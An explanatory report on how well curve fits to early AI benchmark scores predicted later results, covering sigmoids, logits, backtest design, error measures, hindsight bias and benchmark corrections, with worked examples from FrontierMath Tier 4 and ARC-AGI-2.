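# Backtesting benchmark extrapolation: how well early fits predicted later AI scores

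## Benchmark forecasts and why they are tested on the past

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring AI models, usually by the percentage of tasks they solve. Developers run the same benchmarks on successive models, so the scores form a record of progress. Forecasters often fit a curve to these scores and extend it to predict, for instance, that the best model will solve 80% of a set of programming problems by a given month. To judge how much to trust such predictions, researchers can fit a curve only to the scores that existed at some past date, extend it, and measure how far it misses the later scores.

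### Scores, floors and ceilings

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark from 2020, resembles an exam, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. SWE-bench Verified is more like a job, in which a model fixes real bugs in published software and automatic tests check the fixes. On job-like benchmarks, the model works inside a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and instructions, and the scaffold can matter as much as the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A series of scores that mixes the two setups could therefore show a jump even if no model had improved.

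Most forecasts concern the frontier score, the best score any model had reached by a given date or with a given amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training). Pimpale and colleagues place a model on the frontier if no earlier model, or no model with less compute, scored higher. They prefer the frontier score to the average because the best model determines what work machines can take over, and because new risks are most likely to appear first at the frontier.

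Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a model guessing at random on four-option questions gets about 25%. On open-ended problems, it gets close to zero. Models at the floor get about the same score even when their abilities differ. GPT-2 was far better than GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The ceiling is the score of a model that solves every valid item, and it is below 100% when some items are faulty. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. OpenAI found this kind of defect in SWE-bench Verified, where many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct repairs.

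A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, because better models may still spread the scores apart. They measure how tightly the top scores cluster with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty.

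By this index, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The index measures how close the top models' scores are, whether those scores are high or low, so the 29 can include benchmarks on which progress has stalled. The count also depends on a choice about test size, because the standard setting treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For example, if the best model scored 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a hypothetical test of 10,000 questions, the index would be about 0.8 under the standard setting but practically zero if it used all 10,000 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, although their ranking hardly changed.

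A forecaster can therefore learn little about the curve from scores at either extreme. The useful data come from the stretch in between, which is short on many benchmarks.

### Three families of curve

The simplest fit is a straight line in time, y = a + bt, where y is the score, t the date and b the yearly gain. It needs few data points and is easy to read. But a score of 40% that rises 20 points a year would pass 100% after three years. A line can therefore describe only the middle of a benchmark's rise, unless the forecaster applies it to a quantity with no maximum.

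The usual remedy is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly from a floor, steepens, and flattens towards a ceiling:

y = 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, a sets the steepness, and the score passes 50% where x = −b/a. Ho and colleagues suppose that a score rises roughly in step with a model's ability, except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for the model. A sigmoid is a reasonable shape to expect because it joins those three stretches smoothly. The formula runs from 0 to 1, but for four-option questions the forecaster has to rescale it to start at 0.25, which moves the curve's midpoint from 50% to 62.5%.

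Sigmoids are easier to work with when scores are converted to logits, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The logit of 10% is about −2.2, that of 50% is 0, and that of 90% is about 2.2. A frontier that climbs 2.2 logits a year therefore goes from 10% to 50% to 90% to 98.8% in successive years. Its annual gain falls from 40 percentage points to about 9 in the third year, but its logits still follow a straight line, which the forecaster can fit and extend.

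Forecasts use the logarithm of compute because compute grows by multiplication. Differences are measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP used two orders of magnitude more compute than one trained with 10^24. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues put the growth of frontier training compute at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, compute grows by an order of magnitude every 15 to 20 months, so forecasts by compute can be roughly converted into forecasts by date. Dates are easier to use because they are known, whereas developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. Forecasts by date also account for improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses.

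A scaling law is the third kind of fit. It holds that error falls as a power of compute:

E = k·C^(−α)

where E is the error, C the training compute, and k and α are constants estimated from the data. With α = 0.1, every order of magnitude of compute multiplies the error by about 0.79, so an error of 40% would fall to 32% and then to 25%. On logarithmic axes this too is a straight line. The error in question is usually the loss, the quantity that training drives down, and for language models it reflects how badly the model predicts text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented the regularity for language models in 2020, and according to Sarma and colleagues it has been surprisingly consistent across several orders of magnitude. They also caution that nobody has settled how loss relates to the abilities people care about, so a forecaster who starts from a scaling law still has to get from loss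 to a benchmark score.

Despite their different formulas, the families behave similarly near the ceiling. If x in the sigmoid is the natural logarithm of compute, the remaining error there shrinks as a power of compute, as it does in a scaling law. The families differ most at the low end, where scores on a new benchmark are in its first months.

### Curves that agree early and part later

Suppose the frontier score on a new benchmark starts at 1% and nearly doubles every six months. Two sigmoids fit these scores equally well, one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 50%. The ceiling might be 50% because half of the items are faulty or need an ability that current training does not produce. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

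| Half-years since first score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 6 | 39% | 28% |
| 8 | 72% | 42% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% |

After a year and a half the curves differ by half a percentage point, or one question on a 200-question test, which is too little for any fit to distinguish them. Three and a half years later they are 43 points apart. Forecasters often avoid this difficulty by fixing the ceiling in advance. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with a different scale. Fixing the ceiling makes the fit stable, but any error in the assumed value shows up only in late data. Steepness is also hard to estimate early. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most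 of the scores on them still lie on the flat part of the curve.

The same ambiguity has produced a dispute. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a time horizon for each model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines this as the time a human needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, and puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. METR fitted an exponential curve to these horizons and reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

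Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid instead of an exponential to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. They also modelled the time horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the newer practice of training models to work through a problem in steps. This model's projections stay close to those of METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, after which the exponential keeps accelerating and the product levels off. Because a time horizon has no maximum score, the flattening is a claim about AI progress and not a result of the scoring rule.

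Goodness of fit was a poor basis for choosing between the two curves. The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise that error. METR had instead minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives much more weight to the short horizons of early models. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair. They also scored every curve on the same data used to fit it, because there were too few models to set any aside. They presented their result as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, without claiming that a plateau was certain, and proposed checking which curve better predicted new models as they appeared.

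### Why anyone wants the forecast

Much of the interest in benchmark forecasts comes from safety policy. Several AI developers have defined dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability in areas such as cyber attack or biology at which they consider stronger safeguards necessary. OpenAI does this in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for tracking and preparing for capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI included risk forecasting among the responsible team's duties, along with evaluation and monitoring.

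Evaluation alone may give little warning of new capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, after rating its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". It had reached this conclusion only the night before, from test results and expert assessments. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model as Astra, which was still unreleased, and described work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Safeguards needed during training must be in place before the trained model can be tested, so a usable forecast would have to arrive months earlier.

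European AI regulation now involves forecasting. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers" of risk. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the Code have since discussed with the European Commission how to produce such estimates and whether to combine them into an industry-wide view.

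Sarma and colleagues review four ways to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a broader target than any single threshold: expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. They credit extrapolation with resting on observed data, but fault it for assuming continuity, so that it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. They add that all four methods share another weakness, because nobody can grade predictions of an event that has not happened. Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade because the predicted scores usually arrive within months or a few years, and many old scores already exist.

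### Backtests and forecasts published in advance

A backtest uses these past results. The analyst picks a cutoff, which can be a date or an amount of compute, fits the method only to data from before the cutoff, and compares its predictions with later results. Repeating this with several cutoffs and benchmarks produces a record of errors in an afternoon, whereas waiting for new models would take years. The weakness of a backtest is hindsight. The analyst already knows the later results and may, even unintentionally, choose a curve, a set of models or a cutoff that makes the predictions match them.

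A forecast published in advance avoids that problem because it is made before the scores exist. But such forecasts are few and take a long time to check, and a single hit or miss may be luck. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 language models whose scores were already known. They then used one of the better methods to predict scores on three other benchmarks at the start of 2026, and published those predictions in February 2025.

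## How a backtest is built and scored

In a backtest, the analyst chooses a series of scores, sets a cutoff, fits a curve to the scores before it, predicts the later scores and measures the errors. The analyst then moves the cutoff forward and repeats the process. Each step involves choices, some of which can decide whether a method looks good or bad.

### Choosing the series

A benchmark rarely has one agreed list of scores. Akhtar and colleagues found that the same benchmark may have several leaderboards with different test setups, and that many of them lack recent models. A single model can also have several scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the same model separately for each effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. When it combines benchmarks into its general capability index, it keeps only the highest score. A backtest can use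 either approach, but the analyst has to choose one before seeing which gives the smaller error.

Forecasting scores from compute requires each model's training compute and score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public records for 62 models and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon. A backtest that held out three of those seven models would have only four left to fit.

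The analyst must also decide whether to predict the scores of all models or only those at the frontier. An all-model backtest measures the error for every model released after the cutoff, including small, cheap ones that were not meant to set records. A curve based on release date will miss many of these badly, even if it tracks the best models well. A frontier backtest includes only the record-setters, which suits most forecasts better but leaves few points to score. Pimpale and colleagues ran both kinds. In the frontier version, they skipped any test period without a record-setting model and warned that the errors were likely to be noisier.

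Luck also slightly inflates frontier scores. Suppose ten models each have a true success rate of 50% on a test of 100 questions. Chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the ten will score nearly 58% on average. A forecaster who fits a curve to all models and compares it with the best score will see a gap of about 8 points, even if the curve is right.

### Moving the cutoff

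Forecasting researchers call the cutoff the origin. A fixed-origin test has only one origin, so the result depends heavily on what happened just after it. In a rolling-origin test, the analyst repeatedly moves the origin forward and makes new predictions each time. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) reviews these designs for forecasting in general. For a single series, Tashman recommends using rolling origins and several test periods, and re-estimating the curve's coefficients at each origin. The alternative is to feed new scores into a curve without updating its coefficients, which a real forecaster would not do.

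As the cutoff advances, the analyst can keep all the earlier data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest scores as new ones come in (a rolling window of fixed length). A rolling window adapts faster when the pace of progress changes, but it leaves a smaller sample, and benchmark series are already short. Pimpale and colleagues used an expanding window and divided their models into four blocks by release date.

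In this invented example, the frontier on a benchmark is 8%, 14%, 25%, 37%, 55% and 60% on six dates half a year apart. The backtest fits a straight line to the logits of all scores before the cutoff and predicts the next score. The last two columns show the errors of two simple forecasts. "No change" repeats the latest score, and "same gain" adds the latest half-year's increase to it. A plus sign means the forecast was too high.

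| Scores used | Line's forecast | Result | Line's miss | "No change" | "Same gain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 39.1% | 37% | +2.1 | −12 | −1 |
| First four | 53.5% | 55% | −1.5 | −18 | −6 |
| First five | 69.7% | 60% | +9.7 | −5 | +13 |

The third cutoff tests how the method performs when progress slows. An analyst who stopped after the second cutoff would have reported that the method was accurate to about two points.

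All these forecasts have a lead time of six months. Extending the line from the first cutoff by 18 months, to the last score, gives a forecast of 71%, which misses by 11 points. Analysts should report misses at different lead times separately, because an average across lead times would depend on how many forecasts of each they included.

### Measuring the miss

The simplest measure is the absolute error in percentage points, which averages 4.4 points for the line in the example. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss, is 5.8 points. It is higher because squaring gives the 9.7-point miss most of the weight. Neither measure shows direction, so it helps to also report the average signed error. Here it is +3.4 points, so the forecasts were too high on average.

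Percentage points treat a miss near the floor or the ceiling as small, even when the forecast was wrong about how fast models were improving. Errors in logits correct for this. A miss of one logit means that the odds of success were wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and its size in percentage points depends on where it occurs:

| Forecast | Result one logit higher | Miss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
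| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

A method tested mainly on new or nearly saturated benchmarks can therefore have a small average error in points even if it does poorly on benchmarks whose scores are in the middle of their rise. The three misses are equal in logits, but they may not matter equally in practice. Someone who wants to know how much work a model can do may care far more about the middle row, while someone watching for the first signs of a new ability may care most about the top row.

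But logits magnify noise in scores near 0% or 100%. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, now has 43 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists two of them as public. On the 41 private ones, a model that solves two problems instead of one gains only 2.4 percentage points but 0.72 logits. A score of zero has no finite logit, so analysts commonly add half a success and half a failure to the count. The result then depends on the size of the test, with zero out of 41 becoming −4.4 and zero out of 500 becoming −6.9.

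For planning, the most useful measure is often the error in the date at which the frontier reaches some level. In the example, the line fitted to the first five scores passes 60% about four months before the frontier did. The date error depends on the pace of progress, so a forecast that is 10 points off is wrong by six months if the frontier gains 20 points a year, but by two years if it gains 5. If models were forecast to reach 80% last year and still have not, the date error is unknown and still growing. Leaving such cases out of the average removes the most over-optimistic forecasts.

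Many forecasters give a range instead of a single number. They may state, for example, that the score has a 90% chance of being below 70%. Pinball loss scores a boundary of this kind. If q is the boundary, τ the stated chance that the result will fall below it, and y the result, then

loss = τ(y − q) if y is at or above q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

With q at 70% and τ at 0.9, a result of 80% gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while a result of 60% gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. The penalty is larger above the boundary because results there are supposed to be rare. Over many forecasts, the average loss is lowest for a forecaster who states the true 90th-percentile boundary. Raising q from 70% to 95% for safety would increase the loss on the 60% result from 1 point to 3.5.

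Coverage, the share of results that fell inside the stated ranges, is easier to read. For 80% ranges, it should be close to 80%. But a forecaster can get 100% coverage by always answering "between 0 and 100%", so coverage needs to be reported with pinball loss or the width of the ranges. Estimating coverage also takes many forecasts. Even if a method's 80% ranges are exactly right, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of ten independent results will fall inside them.

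### Simple baselines

The fitted line's average error of 4.4 points means little without a comparison to forecasts that take almost no effort. In the example, "no change" missed by 11.7 points on average and "same gain" by 6.7. The fitted line beat both, but its advantage was less clear than it looked after the first two forecasts, and at the last cutoff "no change" was the most accurate of the three.

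A method should have to beat both baselines because "no change" does badly when scores are climbing fast and "same gain" does badly when the pace changes. The size of a method's error should also be judged against how much scores rose. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. "No change" would have missed by 6 points, so a method that missed by 5 would have added little. On a benchmark that rose by 18 points in the same time, a 5-point miss would be a good result.

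Near the ceiling, the second baseline is a fairer comparison if it adds the gain in logits rather than percentage points, because the logit version can never pass 100%. Adding another 6 points to 80.9% gives 86.9%, while adding the same gain in logits gives 85.7%.

### How hindsight flatters a method

Testing a method only on benchmarks known for having been beaten makes it look better than it is. An S-curve that rises to 100% will do well on these, because the analyst chose them for rising to nearly 100%. It would do badly on benchmarks where progress stalled at 40%.

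About half of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined fell short of high saturation. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The sample probably left out tests that developers had abandoned, because benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard.

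The remedy is to choose benchmarks using only what was known at the cutoff. For instance, an analyst could include every benchmark that had at least four frontier scores by then, whatever happened afterwards. This fits Tashman's advice that the results of forecasting competitions generalise better when the organisers describe precisely which groups of series they used.

A backtest can also use hindsight in setting the ceiling. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of faulty problems in FrontierMath rose sharply within months. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that early human reviews had suggested about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its index now uses error rates of 43% for the three easier tiers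 and 40% for Tier 4. If no model can get credit on a faulty problem, the implied ceiling on Tier 4 is 60%, but a forecaster who relied on the early reviews would have set it at about 95%.

The assumed ceiling changes the shape of the forecast. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6% on the uncorrected Tier 4. On an S-curve with a 95% ceiling, that score is below the midpoint, where progress is still speeding up. With a 60% ceiling, it is well above the midpoint, and progress should already be slowing. A backtest with a 2025 cutoff that assumes the 60% ceiling uses information nobody had at the time.

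Analysts can also mislead themselves by trying many versions of a method and reporting the one with the smallest error. Three curves, three window lengths and two definitions of the frontier already make 18 combinations. Suppose that 20 methods all have a true typical error of 10 points, and that a short backtest measures this error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measurement errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have an error of about 6.3 points. Trying several cutoffs can mislead in the same way. It is safer to choose the method on one group of benchmarks and report its error on another, or at least to publish the results of every version tried.

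The last common mistake is to count near-identical results as independent evidence. A developer may release one model in three sizes, or a leaderboard may list it at three effort settings. If some of these variants fall before the cutoff and others after it, the analyst is predicting scores that are already almost known. Even when all of them fall after the cutoff, they add little information. If n misses all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

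n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent misses. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9.

Forecasts made from different cutoffs can overlap in the same way. In the invented example, the lines from the three cutoffs predict 71%, 69% and 70% for the last score, which turned out to be 60%. One slowdown caused all three misses, so they are not independent failures. Results can also share a source. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the collection was about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. Costa points out that results from one set of tasks and one scoring process can share the same errors, but does not present the concentration as a fault in METR's work.

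### When the scores themselves change

A backtest treats the later scores as the truth. In 2026, audits of two leading benchmarks showed that this can be unsafe.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description did not mention. If a model could solve none of the 82, its maximum score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time. Some of the slowdown on this benchmark may therefore have come from its defects rather than from limits on the models.

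The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the problem description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 supplied it by drawing, in its written reasoning, on knowledge of the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested three models from different developers and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks, evidently because they had seen these in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. No corrected series exists, so an analyst who scores an old forecast against later results cannot tell how much of the miss came from the forecast and how much from the benchmark.

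FrontierMath does have a corrected version, but its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. OpenAI had reported 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old set. Digital Applied reports 72.5% for the same model on the new set, citing a secondary leaderboard with a margin of about 7 points. An analyst who joined the two versions without adjustment would see a jump of 37 points, or 1.6 logits, with no change in the model. Digital Applied also reports that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so the old scores were still useful for comparing models, but much less useful for predicting when a model would reach a given score.

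Adjusting the old scores is only a partial solution. If 40% of the problems were unsolvable as written, GPT-5.5's 35.4% corresponds to 35.4/0.6 = 59% of the solvable ones, which is still 13 points below the reported new score. Part of that gap may be chance, since the test is small. The adjustment also assumes that the model would do as well on the repaired problems as on those that were sound from the start.

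Smaller changes can go unnoticed because the benchmark's name stays the same. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model could process and produce per problem tenfold in November 2025. It reran only a selection of recent strong models under the new limit. In January 2026 it changed several scores again after finding faults in two problems. Today's list of scores therefore differs from the one a forecaster saw in October 2025. A strict backtest would use a copy saved before the cutoff.

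Costa examined what happens when an organisation replaces the whole test. For seven systems that METR had measured on both its old task suite (Time Horizon 1.0) and its new one (1.1), he fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two results. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Time horizons that doubled every 7 months on the old suite would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. An analyst who checked a trend fitted to the old results against the new ones could mistake this for faster progress.

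The estimate is rough, although no single system was responsible for it. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The method treats the old time horizons as exact, although they are uncertain too. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. To detect a departure of 10%, METR would need results for about 31 systems on both suites, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

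For benchmarks scored in percentages, the choice of scale can affect whether a forecaster can continue an old series on a new version by subtracting a constant. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options and more reasoning. The slope was 0.976 in logits, close to the 1 that would allow this, but 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the score. Six systems are too few to show that the difference in logits is constant, as the slope's confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa recommends that the makers of a new version test it on models chosen to span the old range of scores, so that forecasters can estimate the link before they need it.

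## Straight lines and S-curves fitted to release dates

Anyone can forecast scores from release dates using only a public leaderboard. But a straight line and a sigmoid fitted to the same early scores can diverge by tens of points within a year.

### The straight line

A frontier that climbs 2.2 logits a year, as in the earlier example, scores 1.2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8% in successive years. A line through the first two scores predicts 19% for the third year and 28% for the fourth, far below the true 50% and 90%. A line fitted a year later, through 10% and 50%, predicts exactly 90% for the next year, because the sigmoid is symmetrical about its midpoint, but 130% for the year after that. A backtest that covers only the middle of the rise can therefore make a straight line look excellent.

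The error is worst for tasks that models can barely do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that a line fitted to scores near zero may put saturation decades or centuries away. He accepts extrapolation for tasks on which models have minimal competence. For other tasks, he would estimate difficulty, starting from the computing power and experience a human brain needs to learn them. This method avoids relying on the flat part of the curve, but it is imprecise. His estimate of the computation still needed to find brain-like algorithms spans at least 15 orders of magnitude, and he uses it to calculate a probability of human-level AI by 2030 rather than a date for any benchmark.

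### The sigmoid with a fixed ceiling

If the forecaster fixes the ceiling at 100%, only the slope and the midpoint are unknown, but a few early scores leave the slope very uncertain. Suppose a model solves 2 of 100 problems and its successor, six months later, solves 5. Extending a straight line through the logits of these two scores by another year gives a forecast of 26%. The forecast would be 59% if the first model had solved one problem instead of two, and 13% if it had solved three.

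More scores reduce this error, but the logit transform magnifies noise near the floor, so the lowest scores still influence the slope more than their precision justifies. A forecaster can give low scores less weight, but this leaves even fewer useful points in a benchmark's first months.

### The sigmoid with a free ceiling

Leaving the ceiling free adds a third unknown. Three scores at equal intervals, y₀, y₁ and y₂, are just enough to determine the curve. If u stands for 1/y, the ceiling M follows from

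1/M = (u₀u₂ − u₁²)/(u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

While scores are growing almost exponentially, u₀u₂ and u₁² are nearly equal. The fitted ceiling then depends on the small difference between them, so a slight error in one score can change the ceiling greatly. The table, calculated for this reference, uses three scores from a sigmoid whose true ceiling is 100% and whose odds triple at each step. It shows the fitted ceiling when the last score is 5% too low or too high in relative terms, such as 9.5% or 10.5% instead of 10%.

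| True last score | Ceiling if it reads 5% low | Ceiling if it reads 5% high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | none |
| 25% | 68% | 177% |
| 50% | 81% | 128% |
| 90% | 90% | 116% |

Research on S-curves in other fields found errors of a similar size at the midpoint. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling stayed below 20% with 90% confidence. At that confidence level, the estimate for a true ceiling of 100% could fall anywhere between 80% and 120%.

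Young benchmarks fail both conditions because their scores have not covered half the range and are too imprecise. For the standard error to be a tenth of the score, a test needs about 100 questions when the score is 50%, but about 1,900 when it is 5%. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, originally had 48 private problems.

Sampling error is only part of the noise. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, points out that the relevant uncertainty is how far the data deviate from the smooth curve, even when every figure is exact. His example is the Nobel Prize, which nobody received in some war years. Model releases cause similar irregularities, since the best score can stay flat for months and then jump in a day.

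According to Modis, fitting programs are also generally biased towards a low ceiling, and noisy data make the bias worse. He compensates by making several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He regards this as bad luck within the expected error, but his method also relies on the forecaster's judgement of which ceilings are reasonable.

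A safer way to set a lower limit on a benchmark's ceiling is to count the problems that any model has ever solved. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved at least once, so a fitted ceiling of 40% would have been too low. The count cannot set an upper limit, because new models solve new problems. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version of the three easier tiers.

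### FrontierMath Tier 4

The Tier 4 record shows all these problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave the best score shortly after launch as 6.3%. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, but five of the eight that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs came from the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Later scores on the original set come from Epoch AI and from *FrontierMath* on the comparison site LMLearning.

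| Date | Best score found | System | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6.3% | o4-mini | Original |
| October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Original |
| November 2025 | 19% | Gemini 3 Pro | Original |
| December 2025 | 31.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original |
| March 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original |
| April 2026 | 39.6% | GPT-5.5 Pro | Original |
| May 2026 | 48% | Google DeepMind system | Original |
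| June 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected |
| Early September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected |
| Late September 2026 | 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol | Corrected |

The 48% is the least well-supported entry, because Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology news site, warned that Google DeepMind itself had claimed the record and that nobody had confirmed who ran the evaluation. The score for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two September scores come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies them from Epoch AI's published data.

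Even with only two scores, the choice of curve changes the forecast. A rise from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026 is 4.3 points a month, so a straight line reaches 65% in September 2026. An S-curve, which is a straight line in logits, rises 0.286 logits a month and reaches 74% by the same date. Starting from 6.3% instead of 5% lowers these forecasts by no more than two points. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is 32 points above the straight-line forecast and 23 above the S-curve forecast.

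Part of this miss arose because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's problem set in June. On the corrected set, LLM Reference lists GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, at 19.5%, and The Decoder gives about 75% for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. A logit line through these two scores reaches 94% by 3 September, 4 points below Astra's score, while a straight line reaches 112%. The correction also raised GPT-5.5's score far more than GPT-5 Pro's (by 1.7 logits against 0.5), so shifting all the old scores by the same amount would not have fixed the original forecast. These fits don't test either method, because a line always fits two points perfectly and choosing a different pair would change the result.

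The old scores also show the bias towards a low ceiling. A least-squares fit of a sigmoid with a free ceiling to the six scores from July 2025 to April 2026, calculated for this reference, puts the ceiling at about 42%. That is only slightly above the last of those scores, 39.6%, because the record had risen by only 1.6 points since March. The reported score of 48% passed this ceiling within weeks. Faulty problems probably did keep scores on the original set below 100%, but it was impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the slowdown came from that limit or from a short pause between major models.

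### A backtest on ARC-AGI-2

A fairer comparison needs more points and several cutoffs. The small backtest below, made for this report, uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a model sees a few grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The earliest scores come from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* and the latest from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The scores in between come from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, which marks them as reported by the developers.

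| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 1.3% |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 6.5% |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
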